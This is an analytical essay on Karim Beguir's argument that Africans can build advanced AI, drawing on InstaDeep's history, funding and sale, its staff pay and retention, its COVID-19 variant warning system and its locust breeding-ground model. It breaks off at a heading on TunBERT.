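# Karim Beguir on Africa's place in global AI development

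## Beguir's argument and the company it rests on

Karim Beguir is a French-Tunisian mathematician and the co-founder and chief executive of the artificial intelligence company InstaDeep. He started it in Tunisia in 2014 with Zohra Slim, a self-taught software engineer, and the German biotechnology firm BioNTech bought it in 2023. InstaDeep specialises in decision-making AI, such as software that plans train schedules, the packing of shipping containers or the layout of circuit boards. It also makes tools for designing proteins. In interviews and talks, Beguir uses the company's history to argue that Africans can build advanced AI themselves and should not only use what others build.

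Beguir grew up in Tataouine, a town at the edge of the Tunisian desert. His father, a Tunisian doctor, had chosen to practise there after qualifying in France. Gouverneur (2024) reports in *Karim Beguir* that his mother was a Frenchwoman who taught history and geography. Beguir studied applied mathematics at the École Polytechnique in France and the Courant Institute in New York, then worked in finance for JPMorgan and Bank of America. Endeavor, a network for entrepreneurs whose fund invested in InstaDeep, presents his father's return to Tataouine as the model for Beguir's own return.

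### The argument

Beguir's argument starts from the claim that AI is essential to Africa's success this century because it is the transformational technology of the time. He said this in TechCrunch's *InstaDeep’s acquisition is a classic case of an African startup gone global*, which appeared after BioNTech announced the purchase. He also said that AI has a much lower barrier to entry than older technologies, which belonged to established companies and powerful states.

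In a 2024 profile in TIME, Beguir said that many businesses have to adopt AI for whole economies to benefit, rather than just the few firms at the forefront. Businesses that hold back may come to depend on technology from other countries. He named rising inequality as one of the major risks of AI. To counter it, he wants communities around the world to "appropriate the technology" and learn to use it for their own needs.

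He also wants Africans to make AI products, and not only to catch up. He argued in an interview with Thomas, in *African AI pioneer InstaDeep ready for future after €500m takeover*, that people who live with a problem understand it. OpenAI and Microsoft are not necessarily the best placed to solve a problem that affects one African community, and a company from that community can build a business on solving it if enough people share it. Such companies would create locally owned data as they grew.

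Beguir gives two more reasons in *InstaDeep CEO takes AI from Tunis to London*, an interview by Khiri (2024) for the news agency AFP. He said that applications young Africans develop for African communities are much less likely to show bias against those communities than applications from Silicon Valley or Asia. He also said that "selling raw natural resources is not enough" and that AI gives African economies a way into more valuable work than exporting fuels and minerals.

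The claim about bias needs qualifying, because a developer in Lagos who builds on a foreign model starts with its biases, though she is better placed to notice them and has more reason to correct them. The claim about raw materials depends on who owns the resulting companies and where their profits go, which matters a good deal in InstaDeep's case.

### Three meanings of "build"

"Building AI" can mean activities that differ enormously in cost. A company can adopt AI by buying or downloading a system and fitting it to its own work. It can produce applications or published research of international standard. Or it can train frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which takes very large amounts of computing power.

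Beguir's comments to TIME about dependence and inequality support adopting AI, but adoption alone addresses only the inequality. A Tunisian bank that runs its customer service on an American model may become more productive and so keep up with its foreign rivals, but it also depends on a foreign supplier that can raise prices or withdraw the service. Reducing that dependence requires someone nearby who can make, modify or replace the system.

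Most of his other remarks are about applications and research. "I believe the African continent can compete and win in deep tech innovation," he told Jackson (2021), in *Hot startup of the month*. Deep tech, his usual term, means products based on a company's own scientific and engineering research. His points about bias, local knowledge and raw materials are also about applications and research, since they concern products an African company could design and sell.

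Beguir never committed himself in these interviews to the view that Africans should train frontier models. He came closest in telling Khiri that people laughed in his face when he said InstaDeep would work at the level of Meta, Google and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He was describing the quality of work he wanted from a small company, at a time when nobody was training general-purpose models on today's scale. He discussed the largest models with Thomas mainly as something regulators should watch. He credited InstaDeep's rapid early progress to open-source AI, meaning models or code that their makers publish for others to use and change.

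The more modest reading makes his position easier to defend, because a company that builds on published work needs far less money than one that tries to match the biggest laboratories. But such a company relies on those laboratories, or others like them, to keep publishing, so some of the dependence he warns about remains.

### From two laptops to a London headquarters

Beguir's main evidence that Africans can do this work is InstaDeep. The story that it started with two laptops, $2,000 and "a lot of enthusiasm" has barely changed over the years, and BBC World Service's *The man who built Africa's largest AI firm* (2026) still introduces him with the laptops and the money. The sum is a fair measure of the founders' cash, but they had other advantages. Beguir had trained at two leading mathematics schools and worked for large banks, and Slim, according to the business site Today Africa, had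 led software teams in India. Beguir told Thomas that the founders also went without salaries "for years", which many would-be founders could not afford to do.

The pair first built websites and experimented with virtual and augmented reality, while investors showed little interest. Beguir then worked through a technical AI research paper that he had expected not to understand. He found that he already knew the mathematics, and decided to make InstaDeep an AI company.

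According to Today Africa, which draws on an interview Beguir gave to the magazine Rest of World, Tunisian firms were baffled by InstaDeep's product and unwilling to pay for it, and the company's early sales in the country came to a few thousand dollars. Its first success was a system that examined images of luxury goods, such as watches and handbags, to judge whether they were genuine. InstaDeep sold it to a client in London about a year later. After that, the founders looked abroad for business.

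In 2018 InstaDeep presented two papers at NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference. Salian (2019), in *The Bright Continent*, called this a rare feat for an African start-up. Salian was writing for the chip company NVIDIA, which had an interest in promoting InstaDeep as a partner, but acceptance at NeurIPS depends on outside reviewers and is good evidence that the work met an international standard. TechCrunch reports that DeepMind, Google and BioNTech found InstaDeep through Beguir's published research, first becoming clients and later partners or investors.

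By then the headquarters had moved, or was about to move, to London. Today Africa dates the move to 2016 but elsewhere places the London incorporation after events of 2017, and Thomas says the London office opened in 2018. The reason for the move is better documented than the year. Today Africa cites Tunisian regulations that made large funding rounds difficult. TechCrunch mentions InstaDeep's wish to become a global company, and adds that most Tunisian start-ups have had to register abroad to reach investors. It also notes that Tunisian start-ups other than InstaDeep raised a total of only $17 million in 2022.

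Tunisia's government did help in one way. Its Startup Act, which gives new companies legal and tax advantages, exempted InstaDeep from employer taxes for five years. Beguir says this let the company hire more people.

### Funding and sale

InstaDeep took no outside capital until 2018. AfricInvest, a pan-African private equity firm, led its first large investment round, the Series A, in May 2019, though Thomas dates the round to 2018. Accounts of the amount vary. Baouendi gives $7 million in *Is Tunisia Poised to Become a Leading Deep Tech Hub in Africa*, and Jackson gives €6.3 million ($7.4 million). TechCrunch's sources said $8.5 million and put the company's value at $30 million.

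The Series B, in January 2022, was more than ten times as large, at $100 million (£74 million in BusinessCloud's report). Alpha Intelligence Capital and CDIB led the round, and the other investors included BioNTech, Google, the investment arm of the German railway Deutsche Bahn, and Chimera and G42 from Abu Dhabi. An African fund had invested early, when the company was cheap and its prospects were doubtful, but the money for expansion came largely from Asia, Europe, the Gulf and the United States.

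InstaDeep had hardly touched that money when BioNTech offered to buy the whole company. The companies announced the deal on 10 January 2023 and completed it in July. Beguir had refused several earlier offers. He told Endeavor that he accepted this one because they had worked closely together for five years and needed everything "under the same roof", partly so that they could share data.

Published prices for the deal range from about €500 million to $700 million, mostly because writers counted and converted the same payments differently. BioNTech agreed to pay about £362 million upfront, in cash and its own shares, and up to £200 million more if InstaDeep met performance targets. The maximum was £562 million. Al-Monitor's *Why Tunisian InstaDeep’s $682m exit may not mark Maghreb's turning point* (2023) converted that to $697 million in its text, despite the lower figure in its headline,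 implying a rate of about $1.24 to the pound. WeeTracker's *Tunisian AI Startup InstaDeep Set To Be Acquired By BioNTech* (2023) made it $684 million, implying a rate of about $1.22. TIME's $680 million and Khiri's $700 million are rounded versions of the same maximum. The £362 million, which WeeTracker put at $440 million, is the only part BioNTech certainly paid.

These figures all exclude the InstaDeep shares BioNTech already held from its earlier investment, so none is a price for the entire company. Latham & Watkins (2023), the law firm that advised Chimera on the sale of its stake, confirms that the £362 million bought only the shares BioNTech did not yet own. The sum of about €500 million that Thomas reports also excludes BioNTech's existing stake. It includes the performance payments but is still well below the euro value of £562 million, probably because the payments are included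 at the amount BioNTech expected to owe rather than at their maximum.

### The COVID-19 variant warning system

The best-known product of the partnership is a system for spotting dangerous variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. InstaDeep and BioNTech began a formal collaboration in November 2020. By late 2021 laboratories were registering thousands of new variants every week, most of them harmless, and could not test each one by experiment. The companies wanted to use genetic sequences alone to pick out the few worth worrying about.

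*Early Computational Detection of Potential High Risk SARS-CoV-2 Variants*, by Beguir, Skwark and colleagues, describes a method that gives each variant two scores. One estimates immune escape, how much mutations help the virus avoid antibodies from vaccination or earlier infection. The other estimates fitness, the variant's potential to spread. Both concern the spike protein, the part of the virus that attaches to human cells.

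The scores draw on two kinds of model. A structural model represents the contact between the spike and ACE2, the receptor on the human cell. A protein language model treats a sequence of amino acids much as a text model treats a sequence of words. According to the review *Microbial Technologies Enhanced by Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare Applications*, the developers first trained the language model on 270 million protein sequences of all kinds, then tuned it on spike sequences from GISAID, the database to which laboratories upload virus genomes. The system combines the two scores into a single ranking that places a variant high if few others beat it on both.

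The researchers checked the scores in the laboratory by measuring how well antibodies blocked pseudoviruses, which are safe stand-ins that carry a given variant's spike protein, and how strongly different spikes bound to the receptor. They also compared the system's warnings with the official labels that the World Health Organization (WHO) gives to variants that need watching.

For that comparison, they ran the analysis for every week from 16 September 2020 to 23 November 2021. BioNTech (2022) reported that the system flagged 12 of the 13 variants that the WHO labelled, on average 58 days before the WHO labelled them. For the variants from Alpha to Mu, laboratories had recorded an average of about 25 cases when the system flagged them, against more than 1,500 when the WHO announced them. The first weeks of the test were before the collaboration began, so at least part of the result reflects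 what the system would have flagged rather than warnings that anyone received at the time.

The "two months" that TIME and Khiri repeated in 2024 comes from this early analysis. The final paper by Beguir and colleagues, published in a journal in 2023, reports a better detection rate but a shorter lead. The system detected all 16 labelled variants, on average more than a month and a half ahead, by selecting less than 0.3% of new variants each week. BioNTech reported about 12,000 variants a week for December 2021, which would give a weekly shortlist of up to about 36, nearly all of which would never receive a WHO label. Such a list is useful to a laboratory deciding what to test next, but it is much weaker than a prediction that one particular variant will spread.

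The lead also varied widely between variants. Murgia and Barnes (2022), writing in the Financial Times, reported 65 days for Alpha but only three for Omicron, which the system flagged on the day its sequence first appeared in GISAID. Emma Hodcroft, an evolutionary geneticist at the University of Bern, told them that many scientists had flagged Omicron the same day. She thought the system could prove useful, but said its predictions were "only as good as the information we have to feed into them". More than 80% of the genomes in GISAID came from North America and Europe. The software would miss a variant that spread first in a country with little sequencing, however good its scores.

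Other groups have since worked on the same problem. Harvard Gazette's *Forecasting the next variant* (2025) describes a method that combines a biophysical model of the virus with AI to choose which mutations to test first. In *Predictive modeling of immune escape and antigenic grouping of SARS-CoV-2 variants*, a study from the vaccine maker Moderna, Nasir, Lee and colleagues (2026) estimate immune escape from published laboratory measurements.

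For Beguir's argument, the warning system is solid evidence that a company with Tunisian origins could do applied research to an international standard. It is less direct evidence about work done in Africa, because six of the paper's thirteen authors came from BioNTech and the two companies' joint laboratory was in London and Mainz.

### Foreign customers, headquarters and owner

A sceptic could read the same history as evidence against Beguir's argument. InstaDeep made its first important sale in London, moved its headquarters there and now belongs to a German company. On this reading, Tunisian talent succeeded by leaving the Tunisian market, then Tunisian law and finally Tunisian ownership. Journalists have been inconsistent about where the company is from. Murgia and Barnes describe it as a "north African AI start-up" and, a few paragraphs later, as "UK-based". Fortune (2022) called it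 London-based in its report on the variant system, as did Fortune (2026) when InstaDeep's former head of research, Alexandre Laterre, joined a new London start-up.

Beguir rejects the choice between the two labels. He told TechCrunch that he wants people to see "a deep tech African startup gone global", and that he founded InstaDeep partly to show that AI had real potential in Africa. He spoke to TIME of a company that can "build a bridge" between Africa and technology centres elsewhere, so that investors fund similar start-ups. TechCrunch's writer agreed with him, arguing that serving clients outside the continent does not make a start-up less African.

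Sceptics doubted that anyone could start a serious AI company in Tunisia, and the single example of InstaDeep is enough to refute them. Its foreign customers strengthen the point, because Google and Deutsche Bahn had no patriotic reason to choose it.

The reply is much less convincing on dependence. Beguir wants African champions partly because the data they create would have local owners, yet he sold the most prominent champion so far to a German company, and easier data sharing was one of his reasons for selling. In 2024 iAfrikan's *InstaDeep’s Next Move, How Africa’s AI Champion Plans To Stay Ahead* asked whether an African-led vision could survive under a global biotechnology company. In his interview with Thomas, Beguir says that InstaDeep remains "operationally independent", takes on outside clients in other fields and has opened an office in Rwanda since the takeover. But that independence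 depends on BioNTech, whose later management could withdraw it.

Early commentary was cautious about whether the InstaDeep deal would attract more investment. Al-Monitor noted that Skype's sale to eBay had helped make Estonia a start-up centre, and that the sale of Paystack, a payments company, had done the same for Nigeria. It expected the InstaDeep deal to produce a few Tunisian millionaires who might found or fund new companies, but thought a comparable shift was less likely in the Maghreb and saw no guarantee that foreign investors would follow. TechCrunch also thought it was too early to expect a surge of venture capital.

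Some money did return to people who invest in Africa. TechCrunch estimated that AfricInvest made at least ten times its stake, and both the fund and InstaDeep said they intended to reinvest. Beguir has since joined the board of Endeavor's Tunisian branch and invested in its fund. In April 2024 he predicted to Khiri that there would be "10 InstaDeeps in 10 years" if African countries remove obstacles such as restrictions on researchers moving between them.

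## Keeping technical talent in Africa

Beguir expects other African companies to follow InstaDeep, but they will need engineers and researchers who could earn more abroad. Brain drain is economists' term for the emigration of skilled people from the country that educated them. Beguir thinks a company can resist it by offering people in Africa the same work and the same chance of getting rich as their colleagues in London or Paris.

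### Beguir's view of African talent

Beguir told Endeavor that African talent is "under-appreciated", and that he built an AI company himself because nobody else believed in the idea. If he is right, companies that recognise good African engineers early have a commercial advantage, because they face less competition in hiring them. That advantage shrinks as other employers notice the talent, which InstaDeep's success has probably helped them do.

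Emmanuel Naim, an old friend of Beguir's who invested early on behalf of Laurion Capital Management, told Endeavor that Beguir once said experts in any field were at most 6 to 12 months ahead of a committed, talented outsider. Naim was recalling a remark from about ten years earlier, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The idea was reasonable for machine learning in the mid-2010s, when the methods were new and researchers published most of them. Still, InstaDeep took about four years after its founding to present papers at NeurIPS, even though Beguir started with an excellent mathematical education. The remark fits frontier AI less well, because much of the knowledge is unpublished or comes from running very large experiments.

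Beguir also told Jackson that Africa has a strength other continents lack, in that its deep tech grows mostly from start-ups and communities rather than from the top down. He said this creates strong ties across countries. The Deep Learning Indaba, the annual gathering and network of African machine-learning researchers, is a good example. Beguir has sat on its steering committee. In United Nations University's *Africa Leading the Global Effort for AI that Works for All*, the researcher Georgina Curto credits the Indaba with developing local talent and applying AI to problems such as health and access to finance.

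These networks also helped InstaDeep to recruit. Beguir told Thomas that he decided to build a pan-African team after meeting the researcher Arnu Pretorius in Stellenbosch in 2018, the year the Indaba met there. Pretorius later became InstaDeep's head of AI research in Africa. Bottom-up growth is probably not unique to Africa, though, since students and hobbyists started many American technology companies. African researchers may also organise themselves because they get so little top-down support.

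Beguir tells African founders that the ambitious should get a job in Europe or the United States, "but if you're mega ambitious, stay home and build." He did not quite follow this advice himself, since he began his career abroad and spoke to Thomas from InstaDeep's London office. He is a better example of an emigrant who comes back with skills and contacts than of someone who never left. Other emigrants have helped from abroad. According to the Institute of Current World Affairs' *Could emigres drive Africa’s economic future?*, tens of thousands of professionals leave the continent each year, but some of them have become its leading investors.

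### Local salaries and equal stock options

InstaDeep set salaries according to the cost of living in each country, so an engineer in Tunis could earn much less than a colleague in London. But Beguir told Thomas that staff in every office were eligible for stock options "purely based on their merit". Most projects involved at least two offices, so that someone in Lagos or Cape Town could work on the same problems as someone in Europe.

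A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a price set now. If the company becomes more valuable, the holder can buy at the old price, sell at the new one and keep the difference. If it does not, the option is worth nothing.

Equal share options matter more to the person on the lower salary. Suppose an engineer in Tunis earns €20,000 a year and a colleague in London earns €80,000. Each has options on 1,000 shares at €10, and a buyer later pays €110 a share. Each gains 1,000 × (€110 − €10) = €100,000, which is five years' salary in Tunis and fifteen months' salary in London. If the company had scaled the options to salaries, the engineer in Tunis would have had options on 250 shares and gained €25,000.

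Suppose another London company offers the Tunisian engineer €80,000 and no options. After living costs, she can save €8,000 a year in Tunis or €20,000 in London, so staying for five years costs her €60,000 in savings. Ignoring tax, the options make up for this on average only if the chance of the sale is at least 60%, and few start-ups have odds that good. At a 10% chance, her options are worth €10,000 on average, and she would need other reasons to stay, such as interesting work or family. Those reasons would have to be stronger still if the London company offered shares too.

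The example also shows a weakness of paying local salaries. Beguir told Thomas that people had "the same projects and same rewards", but of the rewards, only the options were the same. Lower pay is easier to justify where rent and food are cheaper, and it lets a company hire more people for the same money. But an engineer in Tunis pays about as much as anyone else for flights, imported computers and foreign university fees, and she has less money left over for them.

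Beguir says the options paid off. He told Thomas that InstaDeep had created "a good number of millionaires" in Tunisia, Lagos and Cape Town, and that this proved people could succeed while staying at home. Nobody outside the company appears to have confirmed the claim about millionaires, and Beguir didn't say how many there were or in what currency. A million Tunisian dinars was worth only about $320,000 at the time of the sale, and a million Nigerian naira far less.

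The claim is at least plausible for a small group. BioNTech paid roughly $440 million upfront, so an employee who held about 0.23% of the shares it bought would have received $1 million. An early engineer at a start-up might well have held that much. Most of the staff could not have held that much, because the money also went to the founders and outside investors.

The sale also changed what InstaDeep can offer new recruits. BioNTech now owns the whole company, so a new engineer cannot hope for another sale like the one in 2023. BioNTech's articles of association allow it to issue shares to employees of its affiliates, so it could reward InstaDeep's staff with its own stock. But the value of that stock depends mainly on vaccines and cancer drugs, and an engineer in Cape Town can do little to raise it. Beguir described the options policy to Thomas partly in the past tense, and it is unclear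 what, if anything, has replaced it.

### Where the staff work

InstaDeep has grown a great deal since it first raised outside money. Khiri reports that it had 60 employees in 2018. The official Tunisian start-up portal, Startup Tunisia, put the number at about 240 when BioNTech announced its purchase of the company. BioNTech's *Sustainability Report 2023* gives 328 at the end of 2023, and Khiri gives 350 by April 2024. A later profile, *InstaDeep*, on the recruitment site Welcome to the Jungle lists 400.

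BioNTech does not publish a breakdown of InstaDeep's staff by country, but its annual report for 2025 counts employees by continent and type of work, which allows an estimate for Africa as a whole. The category "Other Services Businesses" had the equivalent of 126 full-time employees in Africa at the end of 2023, 153 at the end of 2024 and 143 at the end of 2025.

BioNTech's annual report for 2025 lists 126 African employees in the services category at the end of 2023, and they almost certainly work for InstaDeep. The report lists another 20 outside that category. BioNTech's *Sustainability Report 2025* (2026), which excludes InstaDeep, also gives the group 20 African employees on that date. The 126 would be about 38% of InstaDeep's 328 staff.

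BioNTech's European staff in the same category also fell in 2025, from 391 to 369, so the drop of ten in Africa does not suggest that the company was retreating from that continent in particular. The African offices are smaller than talk of an African champion might suggest. Beguir told Leprince-Ringuet that Paris was InstaDeep's largest office, with 150 employees (Sifted, *Winning in AI will require millions more GPUs. Can Europe get there?*, 2025). That was about as many as all the African offices had together. Most of the Paris staff were AI engineers, researchers and high-performance computing specialists, while BioNTech does not say what its African staff do.

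InstaDeep's African offices may also have changed. In April 2024 Khiri named Tunis, Lagos, Cape Town and Kigali. The profile on Welcome to the Jungle lists all of these except Lagos, either because InstaDeep closed that office or because the profile is incomplete.

BioNTech's staff figures give some indirect evidence about whether African staff stay. In 2024, 15 people left its workforce outside Europe and North America, a count that includes InstaDeep. Africa had 190 of the 290 employees in that group at the end of the year, so even if all 15 had worked there, fewer than one in ten African staff would have left. The departure rate for the whole group was 6.5%, close to the 7% for BioNTech as a whole.

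That is a good result for a company that worries about losing people to richer countries, although it covers only one year. Some employees may have stayed for the performance payments that were part of the sale, and the figures do not show where those who left went. The 2025 figures are less useful because by then BioNTech had bought a company with several hundred employees in Asia.

### Emigration beyond one company

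InstaDeep has roughly 140 jobs in Africa, while tens of thousands of professionals leave the continent each year. However good one company's pay scheme is, it can keep only that company's employees, and most African employers cannot offer shares that a foreign buyer will one day want. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Can West Africa Curb Its Brain Drain*, Financial Times correspondent Aanu Adeoye says most young, educated, middle-class West Africans want to leave. He points to a worldwide shortage of skilled workers, which gives engineers, doctors and nurses a good chance of finding a country that wants them.

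Figures for AI researchers in particular are old and indirect. *Repatriating Talent*, an article about the Johannesburg research lab Lelapa AI, cites a finding that over 74% of foreign-born students who earn an AI doctorate in the United States stay there. The figure dates from about 2022 and covers all nationalities. It also leaves out Africans who studied at home or in Europe, so it cannot show how many African AI researchers have emigrated. It does suggest that people who go abroad for a doctorate, the usual way into the best laboratories, often stay abroad to work.

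Lelapa, whose founders include organisers of the Indaba, has also tried to bring people back, by offering African engineers problems that Silicon Valley has neglected, such as software for isiZulu and other African languages. InstaDeep instead gives its African staff a share of its work for international clients. Lelapa's approach does not depend on clients such as Deutsche Bahn sending work to Africa, but its customers are likely to have less money than InstaDeep's. When the article appeared, Lelapa had raised $2.5 million from investors including Mozilla Ventures and Google's Jeff Dean.

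Beguir partly accepts the objection about scale. He told Thomas that African policymakers also have to help create the conditions for technology companies, and he has suggested several changes to migration and tax rules.

### Visas, free movement and the Startup Act

He complains most often about travel within Africa. He told Khiri that it is sometimes easier for a young African with technology skills to go and work in France than in another African country. This makes brain drain worse. A Senegalese engineer who cannot find a suitable job in Dakar might happily take one in Tunis or Kigali, but she will leave Africa if it is easier to move to Paris.

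African governments have agreed on free movement in principle but have been slow to act on it. The African Union adopted a protocol in 2018 that needs 15 ratifications to take effect, but only four countries had ratified it by 2024. Even with free movement, engineers would probably gather in the few cities with the best jobs, such as Kigali, and some countries would still lose the engineers they trained.

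Beguir praised Rwanda for going further. He told Thomas that President Paul Kagame had announced that any young African who flies to Kigali "is authorised to work". This seems to overstate the policy. In November 2023 Kagame announced visa-free entry for all Africans, which makes it easy to attend an interview or conference but is not a work permit. InstaDeep opened an office in Kigali after the sale, but BioNTech already had a manufacturing site there, so the entry rules may have had little to do with the choice.

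Beguir wants Tunisia to grant many more work visas to foreigners with ten or more years of experience. He told Thomas that many Tunisians want to learn, but the country doesn't have enough expertise to teach them. This seems to conflict with his remark that a talented outsider can nearly catch up with the experts in a year. Both views can hold if newcomers can learn the published science quickly but need experienced colleagues to learn how to choose projects, manage large systems and deal with clients. In that case, a few senior immigrants could make it worthwhile for many younger Tunisians to stay.

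Tunisia's Startup Act, passed in 2018, lowers the cost of employing people and the risk of starting a company. The tax exemption that helped InstaDeep hire is especially useful to research companies, which spend much of their money on salaries long before they have a product to sell. The law also lets employees take a year's leave to found a start-up, so engineers can try it without giving up a secure job. But the law helps only companies with an official start-up label, and it cannot bring Tunisian salaries close to French ones.

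### Project Tatooine

Beguir has also supported training for people who are not yet engineers through Project Tatooine, which began on 23 July 2024 at a business conference in Tunisia. According to African Manager's *Tunisia Global Forum*, the project aims to teach digital and AI skills to 10,000 young people in three years, open 20 digital schools and provide 4,000 internships at technology companies. The schools are mostly in poorer parts of the country, such as Kasserine, Sidi Bouzid and Beguir's home town, Tataouine.

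The training company GoMyCode runs the courses, and InstaDeep and its two founders helped design and support the project. Yahya Bouhlel, GoMyCode's founder, told L'Économiste Maghrébin (2024) that one of the first things Beguir asked him when they met was when GoMyCode would come to Tataouine. The partners began with a smaller programme, Hackerspace Tatooine, which paid 80% of students' fees because money was the main obstacle. Bouhlel said the results and the students' motivation surprised him, and a year later the partners extended the model to the rest of the country.

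The target is ambitious, since GoMyCode had trained more than 15,000 students in eight countries since 2016, or about 1,900 a year. Project Tatooine alone would require more than 3,300 a year, many of them in towns with few technology employers. The project's three years end in July 2027. Neither company appears to have published how many students have finished, how many schools have opened or how many graduates have found work.

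The project also has a different purpose from InstaDeep's pay scheme. Its courses are more likely to produce web developers and people who can use AI tools than researchers who publish at NeurIPS, so it mainly helps Tunisians adopt AI. Bouhlel hopes students will contribute to the global economy from their own cities, which may mean working remotely for foreign companies. That would keep their families and spending in Tunisia, but the foreign companies would still own the products they worked on.

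Beguir may now want to invest in Tataouine more directly. On 8 January 2026 he met the region's governor, Amir Gabssi, to discuss AI investment and jobs for young people. Tunisie Numérique's *Tunisia* (2026), relying on a post by the governor's office, reported that Beguir intended to carry out major projects worth "several billion millimes". A thousand millimes make one dinar, so this is several million dinars, or perhaps one to three million dollars. That could pay for a training centre or a small office for a few years. The announcement named no specific project or starting date.

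## AI for African problems: locust forecasts and a Tunisian language model

Beguir wants young Africans to learn AI partly so that they can solve problems that foreign companies overlook. InstaDeep has worked on two such problems. It developed a system for predicting where desert locusts breed, and it helped make a language model for Tunisian Arabic.

### Business, bias and data

Beguir claims that founders can build a company on a problem they know firsthand. This commercial claim is separate from his claims about bias and data ownership. For example, a Kenyan company might make the fairest medical software in the region and still fail because clinics cannot pay for it.

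Bias can also refer to either of two faults. A system may work badly for some people because its developers had little data about them. TIME gives the example of AI that performs poorly in languages with millions of speakers. The other fault is repeating prejudices in the training text. Local developers can often fix poor performance by collecting better data, but text written by Tunisians contains Tunisian prejudices, which a model trained on it may repeat.

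Seydina Ndiaye, a Senegalese AI researcher whom the United Nations chose for a group of 38 AI experts, shares Beguir's concern about dependence but states it more starkly. He thinks Africa needs a larger part in developing AI, and Khiri quotes him as saying that otherwise "the greatest threat is colonisation by AI". The comparison fits Beguir's complaint about raw materials, since a country could give away its data and then pay for the products that foreign companies make from it. But a university or public laboratory could address Ndiaye's concern as well as a start-up could, because it does not depend on African companies making money.

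### How the locust model works

A swarm covering one square kilometre can contain 80 million locusts and eat as much in a day as 35,000 people. InstaDeep's *New heights* (2025) puts the damage in East Africa and Yemen in 2020 at up to $8.5 billion. In November 2026, the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Latest updates of the locust situation* (2026) reported that locust groups had formed in Mauritania and would continue breeding there.

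Spraying locusts works best before they can fly. Eggs hatch after about two weeks into wingless young called hoppers, and swarms form after about four months. A map of breeding grounds would therefore give control teams weeks to act.

InstaDeep's offices in Nigeria and South Africa began the locust forecasting work with Google. *On pseudo-absence generation and machine learning for locust breeding ground prediction* (Yusuf, Tessera et al., 2021) combines the FAO's records of sightings with 95 days of data on soil, temperature and humidity to predict where hoppers will be seven days later.

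Three years later the team turned to satellite images in *A Geospatial Approach to Predicting Desert Locust Breeding Grounds in Africa* (Yusuf, Yusuf and colleagues, 2024). They started with FAO records of locusts laying eggs and of newly hatched hoppers. For each record they collected images of the surrounding square of land, about 6.7 kilometres across, at three points over the previous 90 days. The images include infrared as well as visible light, which helps distinguish vegetation, bare soil and water.

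InstaDeep's researchers started with Prithvi, a model that IBM and NASA had already trained on satellite images by hiding parts of each image and making the model fill them in. They then trained it further on examples of locust breeding and non-breeding sites to estimate how likely each 30-metre patch of land was to be a breeding ground. They needed only one GPU for this stage.

The model was trained on records from January 2020 to April 2021 and tested on records from July 2021 to July 2023, so it could not score well by memorising the outbreak in its training data. The test set had 820 breeding sites and 820 other sites, and the model classified 83% correctly. The best model that used soil, weather and vegetation data instead of images reached 76%.

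### What "80 to 85% accuracy" means

Beguir told TechCrunch in 2024 that InstaDeep could predict where locusts would breed in the next 30 days with 80 to 85% accuracy. The interview reappeared as Creative Collaboration's *Where we are today in biology AI is similar to GPT* (2024). The accuracy matches the published test, but half the locations in that test were breeding sites, which isn't true of real land.

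If 1 in 100 places in a region is a breeding ground and a control team runs the model on 10,000 places, the model would find 83 of the 100 breeding grounds. It would also flag 17% of the other 9,900 places, or about 1,680. Fewer than one in twenty of the flagged places would have breeding locusts, a much smaller share than "83% accurate" suggests. The map would still be useful, because the team could search about 1,800 places instead of 10,000.

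The choice of negative examples is a bigger problem. Survey teams mostly record the locusts they find, so the researchers picked random points away from any sighting and counted them as places without breeding. Nobody had checked those points, so some may have had locusts, and many were probably places where no expert would have looked for them.

The FAO's records include visits to promising sites where surveyors found no locusts. Yusuf and colleagues left these records out because early experiments suggested they were biased. That may have been right for training, but a control team has to choose between promising sites, and the published test doesn't show how well the model would help with that choice.

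Scores also depend heavily on the test. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, was about 85% accurate in the 2021 paper but only 60% accurate in the 2024 one. The 2021 paper describes its data as balanced, but its scores imply otherwise. It reports an F1 score of 0.906 for logistic regression. F1 is 2T / (2T + E), where T is the share of test points correctly marked as breeding sites and E is the share marked wrongly. Since E is 0.15, T must be about 0.73. At least 73% of the points were therefore breeding sites, and a program that marked every point as a breeding site would have been at least 73% accurate.

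The 30-day figure is harder to trace. The model in the 2021 paper forecasts seven days ahead, and the 2024 paper gives no lead time. InstaDeep may have tested a 30-day forecast without publishing the result, or the number may come from the 30-day spacing of the satellite images. Even a model that only recognised breeding as it happened would be useful, since the swarms would still be months away.

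### InstaGeo and its users

InstaDeep has since built the locust work into InstaGeo, an open-source tool for making maps from satellite images. The tool downloads and prepares the images, trains a model and displays the predictions on a web page, where a user can draw a rectangle on a map, choose a date and download a report. Yusuf, Houndayi and colleagues (2025) say in *InstaGeo* that someone can go from raw images to a usable map in one working day. They also train small models to imitate large ones. These are nearly as accurate and up to eight times smaller, so they are cheaper to run.

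The tool is useful beyond locusts and Africa. The team's most striking result was in mapping crops, where it beat earlier work by 12 percentage points on a measure of overlap between predicted and actual areas. The fields were American, according to *InstaGeo-E2E-Geospatial-ML*, InstaDeep's page for the tool's code.

It is less clear whether anyone uses the model to fight locusts. The Paris Peace Forum's *InstaGeo* (2025) calls it the "first operational model" to predict breeding grounds from these satellites. Yet in January 2025 InstaDeep's *GeoAI Hackathon* (2025) invited programmers to Paris to develop an operational warning system with InstaGeo, which suggests that InstaDeep didn't have one yet. The company's account of the Paris AI summit a month later mentions meetings with officials but no government or agency that uses the forecasts. The 2024 paper promised field checks with the FAO,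 but InstaDeep does not appear to have published any results from them.

FAO's *Desert Locust Information Service* (2025) describes the agency's existing forecasting service, which combines reports from affected countries with weather data and satellite images to forecast up to six weeks ahead. SERVIR's *Locust Monitoring* describes another service that uses satellite data, and lists the FAO and the locust control units of six African countries as its users. InstaDeep would have to show these agencies that its forecasts are better than the ones they already have. There is room for improvement, since Mongabay's *Agencies race to prevent new food crisis as locusts return* (2025) reports that existing forecasting models cover only part of the locust's life cycle.

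A Kenyan example suggests that the missing element was input from the people who would use the forecasts. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, working with colleagues at Cornell, developed a tool that forecasts child malnutrition. They designed its dashboard with Kenya's drought authority, which has made it a formal part of its early warning work, according to the International Livestock Research Institute.

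In InstaDeep's *An early detection system for desert locust outbreaks in Africa*, Arnu Pretorius, who leads the company's African research, was already hoping to find partners who could tell the team how to make its work useful in practice. Beguir treats living near a problem as a form of expertise, but an engineer in Lagos may know no more about locust control than one in California. The experts are the survey teams and control agencies, and a developer from anywhere can work with them.

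### TunBERT

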